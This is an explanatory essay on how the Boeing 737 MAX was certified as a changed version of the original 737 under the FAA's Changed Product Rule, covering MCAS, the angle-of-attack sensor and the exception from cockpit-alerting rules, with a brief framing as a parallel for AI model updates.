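# How the Boeing 737 MAX was certified as a version of an older aircraft, and what that suggests for AI model updates

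## Certificates, pilot ratings and the decision to re-engine the 737

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of a single-aisle passenger jet that Boeing has built since the 1960s. In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves civil aircraft designs in the United States, certified the first MAX as a changed version of the existing 737. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157.

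Investigators then had to ask how much of an approval first given in 1967 should have carried over to an aircraft with new engines and new flight-control software. AI developers face a similar question when they release a model as an update of one they have already tested. The aviation case is far better documented, but it involves specialized terms.

### Type certificates and derivatives

A type certificate is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design. To earn one, the manufacturer shows that the design meets a long list of rules, called the certification basis, which gives the amendment date of each rule. The dates matter because the FAA keeps revising its rules, usually to make them stricter. The 2010 version of a rule on cockpit warnings may require much more than the 1967 version, so a claim that an aircraft "meets the rule" is incomplete without the date.

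A manufacturer that wants to stretch an aircraft's fuselage or fit new engines can apply for an amended type certificate, by which the regulator approves the changed design as a new version of one already approved. An aircraft model approved this way is called a derivative. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explained that the manufacturer has to assess the parts it changed and the parts that the change affects, but can rely on existing evidence for the rest. The report came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that brought together the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators after the second crash. A US regulation, the Changed Product Rule, determines how much of a changed design must meet current rules.

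Every 737 shares one certificate, number A16WE, which the FAA first issued in December 1967. The models fall into four groups.

| Generation | Models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 737-100, 737-200, 737-200C | Certified 1967, in service 1968 |
| Classic | 737-300, 737-400, 737-500 | In service from 1984 |
| Next Generation (NG) | 737-600, 737-700, 737-700C, 737-800, 737-900, 737-900ER | First deliveries 1998, by Boeing's dating |
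| MAX | 737-8, 737-9 | Certified 2017 and 2018 |

The grouping comes from the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020). In its row of models, the 737-8 is the twelfth after the 737-100, which matches the usual description of the MAX as the 12th derivative of the 737. That phrase appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the fullest public account of the program. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Its harsh judgments of Boeing and the FAA need more care than its dates and documents, most of which can be checked.

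### Type ratings and differences training

Pilots have a qualification system parallel to aircraft certification. To fly a large jet, a pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for that type of aircraft, as well as a general licence. The FAA puts all four generations of the 737 under a single rating, B-737. A later draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* adds two MAX models, the 737-7 and the 737-8200, to that rating.

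A shared rating does not mean that pilots can walk from one version to the next with no preparation. The FAA grades the training they need on five levels, A to E:

- Level A: the pilot reads printed material about the differences.
- Level B: the pilot takes a taught or computer-based course. No simulator is necessary.
- Level C: the pilot practises on a device that reproduces the aircraft's systems.
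- Level D: the pilot practises on a device that can also reproduce flight manoeuvres.
- Level E: the pilot trains in a full flight simulator or in the aircraft itself. Differences this large generally mean a separate type rating.

Level D already allows substantial differences. In a Federal Register notice (2007), the FAA gave the example of the Boeing 767-400, whose cockpit displays and switch positions differed enough from those of earlier 767s to reach Level D. Pilots could still carry training credit from one to the other.

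To set the training level, an FAA panel called the Flight Standardization Board compares the new version with an older one. Under the FAA's guidance on these comparisons, *AC 120-53B*, the applicant identifies the older version, called the "base aircraft". According to the FAA's *FSBR B737 Rev 22 Draft*, the board compared the MAX with the 737-800, an NG model, and ran its tests in July and August 2016. The training level therefore reflects the changes from the immediate predecessor and does not account for all the changes made in the half century since the 737-100.

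For an airline with a large 737 fleet, the shared rating is worth a lot of money. Its schedulers can assign any 737 pilot to any 737, and when a new version arrives, pilots can keep flying the old one while they train. The level of training required matters nearly as much as the rating. Suppose an airline has 5,000 pilots on the type and the regulator requires each to complete one four-hour simulator session. Pilots train in pairs, so the airline needs 2,500 sessions, or 10,000 simulator hours. One simulator running day and night would take almost fourteen months, and the airline also pays the pilots for their time in training. A computer course taken on a laptop costs almost nothing by comparison.

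Fortune (2020) reported that one of the MAX's big selling points was that pilots qualified on an earlier 737 would need only a short computer course. The trade blog AirInsight had also pointed out that Southwest and Ryanair, both large 737 operators, would face extra costs if they moved to any other aircraft. Commonality with earlier 737s helped Boeing keep its customers, but only as long as the aircraft it sold them still counted as 737s.

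### From a new aircraft to a re-engined one

On 1 December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus announced the A320neo (short for "new engine option"), a version of the A320, the 737's direct competitor, with new engines. Airbus (2010) promised fuel savings of up to 15 percent, with deliveries from spring 2016.

Boeing's managers did not want to follow Airbus. In October 2010 James Albaugh, who ran the company's commercial aircraft division, called the business case for new engines weaker than he would like. Delta's chief executive said he wished Boeing would do what Airbus was doing, but he expected little innovation in the 737 in the coming years, according to MPR News' *Delta looks at Airbus A320 for Boeing-dominated fleet* (2010). On 14 January 2011 Albaugh told employees that he did not think Boeing would re-engine the 737. Customers, he said, had "a real hard time understanding why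 a re-engined airplane makes sense". He thought the right answer was probably a new small aircraft toward the end of the decade.

Boeing had been studying a new aircraft since 2005 under the name Project Yellowstone, and its chief executive, Jim McNerney, was among those who preferred that option. At an investors' meeting in Seattle, he said he expected a redesign, which would take longer than re-engining but save more fuel. Fox Business' *Boeing may re-engine 737 if it cannot redesign* reported that Boeing would retain the ability to re-engine if the new aircraft did not come together in about nine months. Boeing had therefore never fully ruled out re-engining, and describing its decision as a sudden reversal slightly oversimplifies what happened.

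The plan to wait depended on large customers waiting too. American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. In the spring of 2011 its chief executive, Gerard Arpey, phoned McNerney to say that American was close to a deal for hundreds of Airbus jets and that Boeing would have to move quickly if it wanted a share. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure takes this account from New York Times reporting. On 20 July American announced orders for 260 A320-family aircraft, 130 of them A320neos. It also agreed to take 200 aircraft from Boeing. Of these, 100 were existing NG models, and Boeing (2011) described the other 100 as a commitment to a 737 with new engines, which its board had not yet approved. DW's *American deal* (2011) reported the next day that the order had forced Boeing to shelve its plans for a new model.

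Albaugh gave a different but compatible explanation, saying that Boeing could not have built a new type fast enough. Production was a "stumbling block" because the company could not reach the output that prospective first customers wanted, according to Centre for Aviation's *Production considerations and availability dictated Boeing decision* (2011). He also told FlightGlobal that customers wanted certainty about delivery schedules. An airline that could have A320neos within about five years had little reason to wait for a Boeing design that might be delayed.

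Cost also favored re-engining the 737. Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the market research firm Teal Group, estimated in 2011 that developing an all-new aircraft would cost around $10 billion and re-engining the 737 about $3 billion. These are an outsider's round numbers, not Boeing's own budget figures, but the gap is large even if they are off by a couple of billion dollars.

Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and another $17.4 billion on dividends, according to William Lazonick, an economist at the University of Massachusetts. Those payments came after the 2011 decision and so cannot explain it, but they make it hard to argue that Boeing could not have afforded an extra $7 billion, spread over most of a decade, for an all-new jet. The stronger defence of re-engining the 737 is that an all-new jet would have taken longer, leaving Airbus to sell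 A320neos against an ageing NG for several years.

Boeing's board approved the re-engined aircraft on 30 August 2011, when five airlines had committed to 496 of them. Boeing (2011) said it would burn 16 percent less fuel than Airbus's current offering and 4 percent less than its future one. Deliveries were to begin in 2017. The aircraft sold very well. By November, Boeing (2011) counted more than 600 commitments from eight airlines, and the order book had passed 3,600 by the time the FAA certified the first model.

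The decision to re-engine also determined Boeing's product range for much longer than Albaugh had in mind. *Boeing sees no new single aisle plane until 2040* (Hamilton, 2025) reports that the company believes internally that the 737's replacement will not enter service before 2040.

### Angle of attack, stall and trim

Explaining how the new engines affected the aircraft requires a term from aerodynamics, the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing produces lift by deflecting air downward, and up to a point, a larger angle of attack produces more lift. The angle of attack is different from the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking fast can have a level nose and a large angle of attack, because the air is coming at it from below.

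When a wing meets the air at more than a critical angle, the air stops following the wing's upper surface. Lift drops sharply, and the aircraft begins to fall. This is a stall, and it has nothing to do with an engine stopping. Pilots usually recover by pushing the nose down, so that air flows smoothly over the wing again.

Pilots raise and lower the nose using the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pushing or pulling the control column moves the elevators, hinged panels along the stabilizer's rear edge. On the 737 the whole stabilizer can also tilt, driven by an electric motor or by wheels that the pilots turn by hand. This adjustment, called trim, spares the pilot from holding a constant push or pull on the column as speed and loading change. But the stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, and if it tilts far enough in the wrong direction, a pilot pulling back hard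 on the column may not be able to overcome it.

### Larger engines under a low wing

A modern jet engine gets most of its thrust from the big fan at the front, which pushes air around the hot core. A larger fan produces the same thrust with less fuel because it moves more air at a lower speed, so a more fuel-efficient 737 needed a wider engine. The NG's fan was 61 inches across. At the launch, Boeing was still choosing between 66 and 68 inches for the MAX, according to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing launches 737 MAX with 496 commitments* (2011). It settled on 68 in November, after it had published its fuel-burn figures.

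The new engine was hard to fit under the wing. In the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted baggage into the hold by hand, Boeing designed the 737 to sit close to the ground. The NG's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. To fit the previous engine, Boeing had already reduced the fan diameter, as AirInsight noted, and flattened the bottom of the casing, a shape some pilots nicknamed the "hamster pouch".

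Boeing had no room to use the same method again, so it mounted the new engines further forward and higher on the wing and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches. At launch, it had thought neither fan was likely to need a longer nose gear. The MAX also weighed over 6,500 pounds more than the NG and had a modernized flight deck and a tail cone 43 inches longer, so the word "re-engined" slightly understates the changes.

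Moving the engines changed how the aircraft handled close to a stall, though accounts differ on the mechanism. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* emphasizes the engine casings, or nacelles. At a high angle of attack a nacelle produces lift, and a large one set well forward of the aircraft's centre of gravity pushes the nose up. The committee staff emphasize thrust. With the nose already high, adding power pushed it higher and brought a stall nearer. Engines below the wing have some of that effect on any airliner, including the older 737s. The nacelle explanation is better because it accounts for a change between the NG and the MAX that appeared only in the last few degrees before the stall.

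Pilots would have felt the effect through the control column. Normally, a pilot has to pull harder as the aircraft gets closer to a stall, and the growing resistance serves as a warning. In a steep, high-speed certification manoeuvre called a wind-up turn, the resistance on the MAX slackened when it should have kept building. FAA rules require a smooth response there. Leeham News considers the aircraft perfectly flyable in this region for a pilot who knows about the quirk, but an airliner must still meet the FAA rule. Its assessment fairly corrects the popular belief that the jet could not stay in the air without a computer.

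Boeing added software to the 737 MAX called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack rose too high. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) classes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had.

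## How the MAX was approved under the 1967 type certificate

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing applied on 30 June 2012 to add the 737-8, the first MAX model, to type certificate A16WE. The FAA approved it on 8 March 2017. In between, Boeing and the FAA had to agree which rules the aircraft would meet and which amendment of each rule applied. Much of the aircraft was not new, but it had new engines and a new structure to carry them, new winglets, a reshaped tail, electrically signalled wing spoilers, and MCAS.

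The Changed Product Rule, which governs such cases, is in two sections of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 21.19 covers changes so large that the aircraft needs a new type certificate. Section 21.101 covers other major changes and determines which version of each requirement they must meet.

### Why the FAA wrote the rule

Before the early 1940s, a manufacturer that fitted a different engine to an approved aircraft had to apply for a new type certificate. This did little harm at first because, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (1997), standards changed so little from year to year that a new certificate meant meeting almost the same rules again. As technology advanced faster, the standards changed more, and a new certificate could cost so much that manufacturers might avoid making changes, including ones that would have made an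 aircraft safer. The FAA's predecessor responded by requiring a new certificate only for extensive changes. Under the earlier rule, Boeing would have needed a new certificate for the MAX's engines alone.

For less extensive changes, the manufacturer could choose which rules to meet. The FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022) preserves the old wording of 21.101, under which an applicant complied either with the regulations already in the type certificate or with those in force on the date of application. Manufacturers had little reason to choose the newer, stricter rules. The FAA could require newer rules where the old ones provided no adequate standard for a novel feature, but not simply to raise the level of safety.

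Small changes added up under this arrangement. In its 1997 proposal, the FAA described an unnamed jet airliner whose fuselage had grown by about 40 percent and maximum takeoff weight by 92 percent since the original model. The manufacturer had made these changes through a series of amendments, each of which the FAA had judged too modest to need a new certificate. Another aircraft started with two piston engines and acquired turboprops, a longer and taller fuselage, different landing gear, a modified wing and 42 percent more takeoff weight. The FAA did not claim that such aircraft were unsafe. It noted that in practice they met the intent of most current standards, but objected that manufacturers did not have to show this.

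In June 2000 the FAA issued a final rule under which a manufacturer making a major change starts with the current rules and has to justify using an older one (Federal Register, 2000). Previously, the FAA had to show that the old rules were inadequate. The new procedure became mandatory for airliners on 10 December 2001. The FAA said it wanted an essentially new aircraft, developed in stages, to end up about as safe as a comparable aircraft that began with a new certificate.

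Some in the industry had also complained that changed aircraft had an unfair advantage over new designs, which had to meet later standards. The FAA acknowledged that this complaint had helped to prompt the rulemaking but insisted that the rule's justification was safety. Fairchild, a manufacturer, suspected that the real motive was competition. Another commenter predicted that the rule would make improving old designs so expensive that manufacturers would stop doing it. The FAA disagreed, though its own history of the 1940s suggests that the worry was reasonable.

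### How the rule works

Under the rule, a *substantial* change to an aircraft requires a new type certificate, while an aircraft with a *significant* change can stay on the old certificate but has to meet current requirements unless an exception applies.

The procedure starts with 21.19. The FAA considers whether the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that it calls for "a substantially complete investigation of compliance" with the regulations. If so, the change is substantial. The 1997 proposal listed some typical cases:

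- moving from a high wing to a low wing, or the reverse
- changing the layout of the tail on a larger aircraft
- completely repositioning the engines, for instance from the tail to the wing
- increasing the number of engines in a way that makes the design more complex

The changes on the list are all large enough to see from a distance. Boeing moved the MAX's engines forward and upward but kept them under the wing, so the change did not match anything on the list.

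An earlier version of 21.19 had also automatically required a new type certificate for certain changes, such as any change in the number of engines. The FAA dropped these requirements partly because it kept granting exemptions. In the 1980s, three applicants asked to convert three-engined Boeing 727s to two engines without new certificates. The FAA allowed all three, but required everything affected by the conversion to meet current standards. The 2000 rule made this the general approach, so a manufacturer could keep its certificate if it updated the changed parts to meet those standards.

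If a change is not substantial, section 21.101 applies. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the requirements in force on the date of application. The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the government's continuously updated text of the section, gives the grounds for meeting an older amendment instead. The table lists these grounds with the FAA's examples, most of them from the 1997 proposal. The seat example comes from the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

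| Ground for an exception | What the FAA has to find | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Change not significant | The change is not significant, even when the FAA considers it together with all relevant earlier changes | A small increase in weight; a new flight management system |
| Area not affected | The change does not affect this part of the aircraft | The fabric of a seat, when the manufacturer changes only the seat's fitting |
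| No material safety gain | Meeting the newer rule would not add materially to the aircraft's safety | An existing design with compensating features and a good service record |
| Impractical | The cost of meeting the newer rule is out of proportion to the safety benefit | A redesign that forces the manufacturer to redesign other parts as well |

A change automatically counts as significant if it does not keep the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions on which the FAA certified the earlier aircraft.

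In 1997 the FAA classified installing a flight management system, the computer that handles navigation and route planning, as a non-significant change, and adding a cargo door as a significant one. That makes sense if the concern is a hole in a pressurized fuselage, but an engineer who learned the categories from these examples would have learned to look for structural changes rather than software.

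To decide whether the "impractical" exception applies, the FAA weighs how often the hazard behind the newer rule occurs, how severe it is, how well compliance would reduce it on this particular design, and what resources compliance would take. The manufacturer supplies the initial figures. Even with an exception, the manufacturer cannot use an amendment older than the one already in the type certificate. Where current rules have no adequate standard for a novel or unusual feature, the FAA can write a special condition, which is an extra requirement for that design alone.

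Before the rule took effect, the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, objected to the exception for unaffected areas. It said a manufacturer could "continue to use outdated safety standards indefinitely" in any area it did not touch, and it wanted a point beyond which even those areas had to meet newer standards. Another commenter proposed a review every ten years for aircraft that stayed in production. The FAA rejected periodic reviews, reasoning that if a change did not affect an area, there was no reason to review that area again. It had also argued that forcing manufacturers to redesign well-understood parts could introduce new faults.

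The FAA's argument is sound for a single change but weaker for an aircraft on its twelfth derivative. A part unaffected by the Classic's changes could carry over to the NG and then the MAX under its old rules, without anyone ever having to compare it with a current standard.

### The rewording of December 2012

Just over five months after Boeing applied, the FAA published a change to the wording of section 21.101. Since 2000, the rule had required an applicant to show that the "changed product" complied. FAA regulations define a "product" as an aircraft, an aircraft engine or a propeller. Read literally, the rule required a manufacturer that added a cargo door to show that the entire aircraft complied.

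The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) called this inadvertent. The agency had never applied the rule that way, before or after 2000. The FAA replaced "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change", which limited what the applicant had to prove. An affected area is one that the manufacturer does not propose to change directly but that the proposed change still affects. For example, adding a cargo door may put new loads on the frame or floor elsewhere, and a more powerful engine may alter the minimum speed at which pilots can keep control of the aircraft.

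Only Boeing and Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, commented. Boeing was concerned about paperwork, while Transport Canada worried that manufacturers might now present several design changes one at a time, so that no one would judge their total effect on the aircraft. The FAA replied in 2013 that Transport Canada had confused two separate matters. The FAA would still consider the whole aircraft and all relevant earlier changes when deciding whether a change was significant. The new wording, it said, affected only what the applicant had to prove after that decision, and described long-standing practice.

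The older wording of the rule was in force when Boeing applied to certify the MAX. The FAA published the new wording on 4 December 2012, effective 4 February 2013, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) still printed the older "changed product" version. The FAA's notice did not separately address applications already under way. But the newer wording was the law for most of the program, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review used it to describe what Boeing had to prove.

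According to the FAA, the rewording changed nothing in practice. Even under a literal reading of the older text, Boeing could have shown that the unchanged parts met the amendments they had always met. It would have had to produce evidence for the whole aircraft, which might have drawn more attention to old components, but it would not have had to bring them up to 2012 standards.

### The rules that applied to the MAX

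The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that FAA personnel "had no doubt" that the MAX qualified as a derivative, which meant it didn't need a new certificate. It also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the regulations, policy and guidance in force at the time of the application, both in choosing an amended certificate and in settling the certification basis. These findings carry weight because the panel included foreign members, who had no obvious reason to protect the FAA or Boeing. They rule out a popular account in which Boeing got a new aircraft approved as a derivative by breaking the rules.

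The panel criticized the guidance itself, which explains what counts as a substantial change. The guidance concentrates on large structural changes and does not treat changes in software, or in what pilots or maintenance crews have to do, as substantial. A manufacturer could therefore move a task from the pilot to a computer without coming any closer to needing a new certificate.

The FAA issued the edition that the panel criticized, *AC 21.101-1B*, on 11 March 2016, nearly four years after Boeing applied. It therefore cannot have influenced the decision that Boeing and the FAA made at the start of the program. But the FAA's examples from 1997 have a similar emphasis on wings, tails and engine positions, so the panel's criticism probably applies to the earlier guidance too.

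Despite the certainty about the MAX, FAA officials told the panel that they disagreed about how to apply the rule in general, and some complained that the guidance was vague and incomplete. The panel agreed. Neither the regulations nor the guidance clearly defined "substantial", "affect" or "material", the words the whole procedure depends on.

Once the MAX had passed 21.19 as a derivative, Boeing and the FAA had to settle its certification basis under 21.101. The result was a patchwork:

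- rules as they stood when the FAA first certified the 737 in 1967
- rules as they stood when Boeing applied for the MAX
- amendments from the years in between
- some amendments later than the application, which Boeing chose to meet
- special conditions, exemptions and findings that a different design gave equivalent safety
- "additional design requirements and conditions", a category that the FAA had not defined in its directives or guidance

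The MAX had exceptions to about 40 regulations, including the one on cockpit alerts. A list that long suggests that the FAA treated the MAX as a significant change. If the FAA had found the whole change not significant, Boeing could have kept older amendments throughout without arguing each regulation separately. The aircraft was therefore in the middle category, where current rules are the starting point and exceptions are negotiated.

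The panel called compliance, and certification as a whole, the results of a negotiation between applicant and regulator, and found that the public record did not always show what they had agreed. For example, the MAX's type certificate data sheet, which records its certification basis, showed an exception for 25.607, a rule on fasteners, but none for 25.1302, a rule on whether trained pilots can safely use the cockpit equipment for its intended tasks. A reader would conclude that the whole cockpit met 25.1302, but Boeing had applied it only in part. The panel thought this rule makes sense only for a cockpit as a whole, since pilots use the instruments together.

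An application to change an airliner's design expires after five years. If the FAA has not approved the change by then, the manufacturer has to reapply or choose a later application date, and either way it may face newer rules. The FAA approved the 737-8 less than four months before this deadline, counting from 30 June 2012.

Besides individual parts, the MAX inherited the basic arrangement of its systems from the original 737. In this arrangement, called a federated architecture, functions such as the autopilot, the autothrottle and flight management each have their own computer system, with only loose links between them. The panel noted that engineers had found better methods of design and analysis since the original design, and that Boeing had used some of them on the MAX. Others had been ruled "impractical" under existing regulations and policies. The FAA had no criteria for deciding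 when the core of an old design could no longer support the safety improvements in newer rules.

### An engine, a software function and a sensor

The rule was easy to apply to the engine. Because the engine was new, Boeing had to show that it met the rules in force in June 2012, unless an exception applied. The same requirement covered everything the engine affected, such as the structure that held it and the longer nose gear. The rule works well for changes of this kind because an engineer can trace how the new part affects loads, weights and speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described the process as effective for "discrete changes".

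MCAS, which was software in the flight control computer, was also a change, so the rule required Boeing to show that it complied. But the review was thin. The panel called MCAS a significant functional change and found that nobody had marked it for extra scrutiny of how pilots would deal with it, so no one designed tests for that purpose. The certification documents sent to the FAA also did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. The FAA can write special conditions for novel features, but the panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had not adequately considered novel applications of specific design features on the MAX.

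The wording of the rule matters most for the angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing carried the sensing system over from the NG unchanged, and MCAS relied on its readings. Under 21.101, Boeing had to reassess the system only if MCAS affected it. By the panel's account it did not, since nothing MCAS did could affect the sensor.

The angle-of-attack sensor kept its old approval, although a wrong reading now had a new consequence. On the MAX, a falsely high reading could trigger MCAS, which the NG did not have. Years of service on the NG might show how often the sensor failed, but not what would happen when MCAS acted on the failure. The FAA had long argued that it makes little sense to reopen a well-understood design with an acceptable service record, but that argument depends on the design still doing the same job.

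Working from preliminary accident information, the panel said both crashes appeared to have involved an interaction between the angle-of-attack system and MCAS. It recommended that the FAA add a third category to the rule, so that manufacturers would examine the areas that affect a change as well as the change itself and the areas it affects.

A stricter reading of the existing rule might have caught the problem. The FAA's Federal Register preamble to the 2000 rule described the practice of the time, which was that a manufacturer did not have to prove an area again if the change had not invalidated the original proof. By that test, the sensor would seem to count as affected, because anything Boeing had shown about the consequences of a bad reading was for an aircraft without MCAS. But the panel, which had read the guidance and interviewed the people who used it, still classed the sensor as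 unaffected, which suggests that the narrow reading was normal.

The rule still allowed engineers to trace the connection between MCAS and the sensor. MCAS was itself under review, and an engineer who asked what would happen if it received bad data would have had to consider the sensor next. The exception for unaffected areas made that question easier to skip, but it did not prevent anyone from asking it.

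### Compliance one change at a time

The MAX was approved partly because of how Boeing presented its evidence. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing showed separately that each change and the areas it affected met the relevant regulation. Engineers did several of the risk and failure analyses mostly for single changes or subsystems, not for the whole aircraft. Some of the Boeing engineers who spoke to the panel described a process in which people worked to meet individual requirements without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them.

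Transport Canada had feared a similar problem in 2013, that the FAA might judge the *significance* of changes one by one. The FAA answered that it would still judge significance for the whole aircraft. On the MAX, the piecemeal work came later, when Boeing was proving compliance. The FAA had given Canada no such assurance about that stage, and the new wording expressly limited the applicant's proof to the change and the areas it affected.

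The panel contrasted Boeing's "bottom-up" method with the "top-down" approach it believed 21.101 was designed to produce, which starts from the assumption that a change affects the whole aircraft until shown otherwise. The panel may have misread the rule's history. In the debate before 2000, commenters used "top down" to mean only starting from the newest regulations instead of the oldest. In 2012 the FAA wrote that the section was meant to evaluate the proposed change and its effect on the aircraft, not to certify the entire changed aircraft again. Boeing's method fits that description fairly well, so the panel may have been asking for a new rule more than a return to the original intent of 21.101.

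The case for a new rule rests on the panel's distinction between complicated and complex systems. In a complicated system, effects are in proportion to causes, so an engineer can study the parts and add up the results. In a complex system, a small cause can have a very large effect. The panel accepted that the aircraft alone might be merely complicated. But the aircraft together with its pilots is complex, and methods that work for a complicated system may not work for a complex one. MCAS was a small addition by the measures in 21.19 (design, power, thrust and weight), but its effects depended on a sensor's readings and on what the two pilots understood to be happening.

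Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification complied with FAA regulations. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review of the certification, made a milder point, writing that compliance with every applicable rule does not necessarily ensure safety.

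The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for choosing the certificate and the certification basis, but it did not conclude, as the committee assumed, that the MAX met every rule in that basis. It reviewed only the flight control system, over about five months in 2019, and reported that the fragmented documents made it difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance. It recommended that the FAA recheck the MAX against three regulations, on the flight guidance system, the contents of the flight manual and the demonstration of stalls.

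## The exception from modern cockpit alerting rules

The FAA allowed roughly 40 exceptions on the MAX, including one from section 25.1322 of its airliner rules, which covers the lights, sounds and vibrations that alert pilots to problems. Boeing wanted to keep the 737's existing warnings, which had developed through additions to a 1960s cockpit.

### What the rule requires

The FAA's original airliner rules had no section 25.1322. The agency added it in 1977, prescribing separate coloured lights for different kinds of alert, and did not change it until a rewrite in 2010. The FAA explained then that newer systems, which combined lights, sounds, vibration and written messages, were better at getting pilots' attention and helping them decide what to do. Boeing applied to certify the MAX about two years after the rewrite.

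The current text (FAA, 2022) sorts alerts by urgency. A *warning* means that the pilots must know and act immediately. A *caution* means that they must know immediately but can act later, and an *advisory* means that they should know and may have to act later. Pilots must be able to understand the alerts even when several go off together. Warnings and cautions must reach them through at least two senses, for instance with a light and a sound. The rule also requires a way to silence a false alert that distracts the crew.

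Boeing had been building cockpits along these lines since the early 1980s, when it introduced its engine-indicating and crew-alerting system (EICAS) on the 757 and 767. EICAS shows written messages on a central screen, colour-coded by urgency. According to AviationPros' *Boeing May Ask Congress To Extend MAX 10 Exemption from Safety Rule*, EICAS typically shows pilots both what the problem is and how to deal with it. Every later Boeing jet except the 737 has it. On a 737, a light comes on at the top of the instrument panel, and the pilots look at clusters of switches, dials and lights on an overhead panel to find out what has failed.

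The 737's older alerting system could be badly ambiguous. On Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005, a horn sounded because the cabin was not holding pressure. The same horn warned pilots when the aircraft was wrongly set up for takeoff, and the crew thought it was a false takeoff warning. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft crashed when it ran out of fuel, killing all 121 people aboard. Boeing later added a light so that pilots could tell the two alerts apart.

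### Boeing's case for an exception

Boeing considered EICAS for the MAX. Mike Carriker, its chief pilot for product development, proposed studying it, according to an ethics complaint by the Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank. The company identified the changes needed to the aircraft and to pilots' procedures, then abandoned the plan because of the overall cost. The Seattle Times' *Boeing pushed FAA to relax 737 MAX certification requirements for crew alerts* (2019) describes both Ewbank's complaint and the case Boeing made to the FAA.

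On 14 June 2012, about two weeks before Boeing applied for certification, an employee gave a presentation on the risk that regulators would insist on EICAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the slides. The employee conceded that the 737's current alerts "won't comply with latest regulation" and that a compliant design would resemble the cockpit of the 787 or the 767 tanker. A compliant design would put the program's budget and schedule at considerable risk and require significant extra pilot training at airlines that already flew 737s, which threatened Boeing's plan to sell the MAX as needing no simulator training.

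The employee proposed seeking an exception by arguing that compliance was impractical. The MAX team would need help from Boeing's finance staff on "how to structure our cost story" and support from its authorized representatives, the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA in certification work. The employee warned that the American and European regulators might refuse, but thought Boeing might persuade them, given experience on recent programs.

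The committee emphasizes the embarrassing phrase "cost story", but asking the finance department for help was not improper, because a claim of impracticality depends on the manufacturer's cost figures. It is more troubling that the employee wrote in the slides that Boeing had to convince the FAA that the safety improvement was "not overwhelming". FAA guidance sets a harder test, under which full compliance must bring only a very small increase in safety. A change could easily be worth making even if the safety improvement were not overwhelming.

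On 21 July 2012 the FAA formally classed the MAX as a significant change, which made the 2010 version of the alerting rule the default. Boeing's submission, which The Seattle Times reviewed, rested first on the 737's record. By 2011 the 737 had flown 321 million hours, 80 million of them on the NG. Boeing identified three fatal accidents between 2002 and 2011 in which the alerting system had played a part:

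- Helios, described above.
- Aeroflot-Nord flight 821 (2008, 88 deaths). The captain, disoriented in cloud at night, responded to a "bank angle" voice alert by turning the wrong way. Boeing then designed an alert that announces which way to roll.
- Turkish Airlines flight 1951 (2009, 9 deaths). A faulty altimeter led the autothrottle to cut power on approach, and the pilots noticed the visual low-speed alert too late. Boeing added a voice warning.

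Boeing argued that because it had dealt with each of these problems, there was no reason to expect the MAX's accident rate to differ much from the NG's. It also argued that leaving the cockpit alone was safer, because pilots moving between the MAX and older 737s could be confused by different warnings. About 6,400 737s were already flying, and the MAX would not outnumber the older models until around 2030.

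The record was good, but like the service history of the angle-of-attack sensor, it came from aircraft without MCAS. The three repairs also gave no assurance that the next ambiguous alert would be found before an accident. A Boeing engineer complained anonymously to The Seattle Times that the company had fixed each problem only after people had died. The FAA had not required airlines to install the voice alerts introduced after the Turkish and Aeroflot-Nord crashes, so some older 737s may have kept flying without them.

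Boeing then put the cost of full compliance at more than $10 billion in 2013 dollars, which covered redesigning the systems and revising the training and documentation used by 75,000 pilots and many mechanics. The analyst Richard Aboulafia had estimated that developing an entire new aircraft would cost as much, though his figure left out airlines' training costs. In 2022 analysts at MITRE, a non-profit that the FAA had commissioned to study its certification process, made the same comparison and concluded that the FAA could not have effectively evaluated Boeing's number, according to AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022).

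The FAA knew that Boeing had another motive. On 6 February 2014 it noted that the two sides might disagree about the reasons for some of the proposed exceptions. It wrote that Boeing had cited keeping the flight deck in common with the rest of the 737 fleet as a "major reason". Boeing had also told the FAA that a system like EICAS would greatly affect the type rating and the level of training NG pilots needed. Preserving a shared type rating is not one of the grounds for an exception, so it could count only through the cost of retraining pilots.

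In April 2014, the FAA accepted that the safety benefit was "not commensurate with the costs necessary to comply". The public had no chance to object, because the FAA can grant an *exception* under the Changed Product Rule without publishing a notice or inviting comments. If Boeing had asked for an *exemption*, the FAA would have had to do both.

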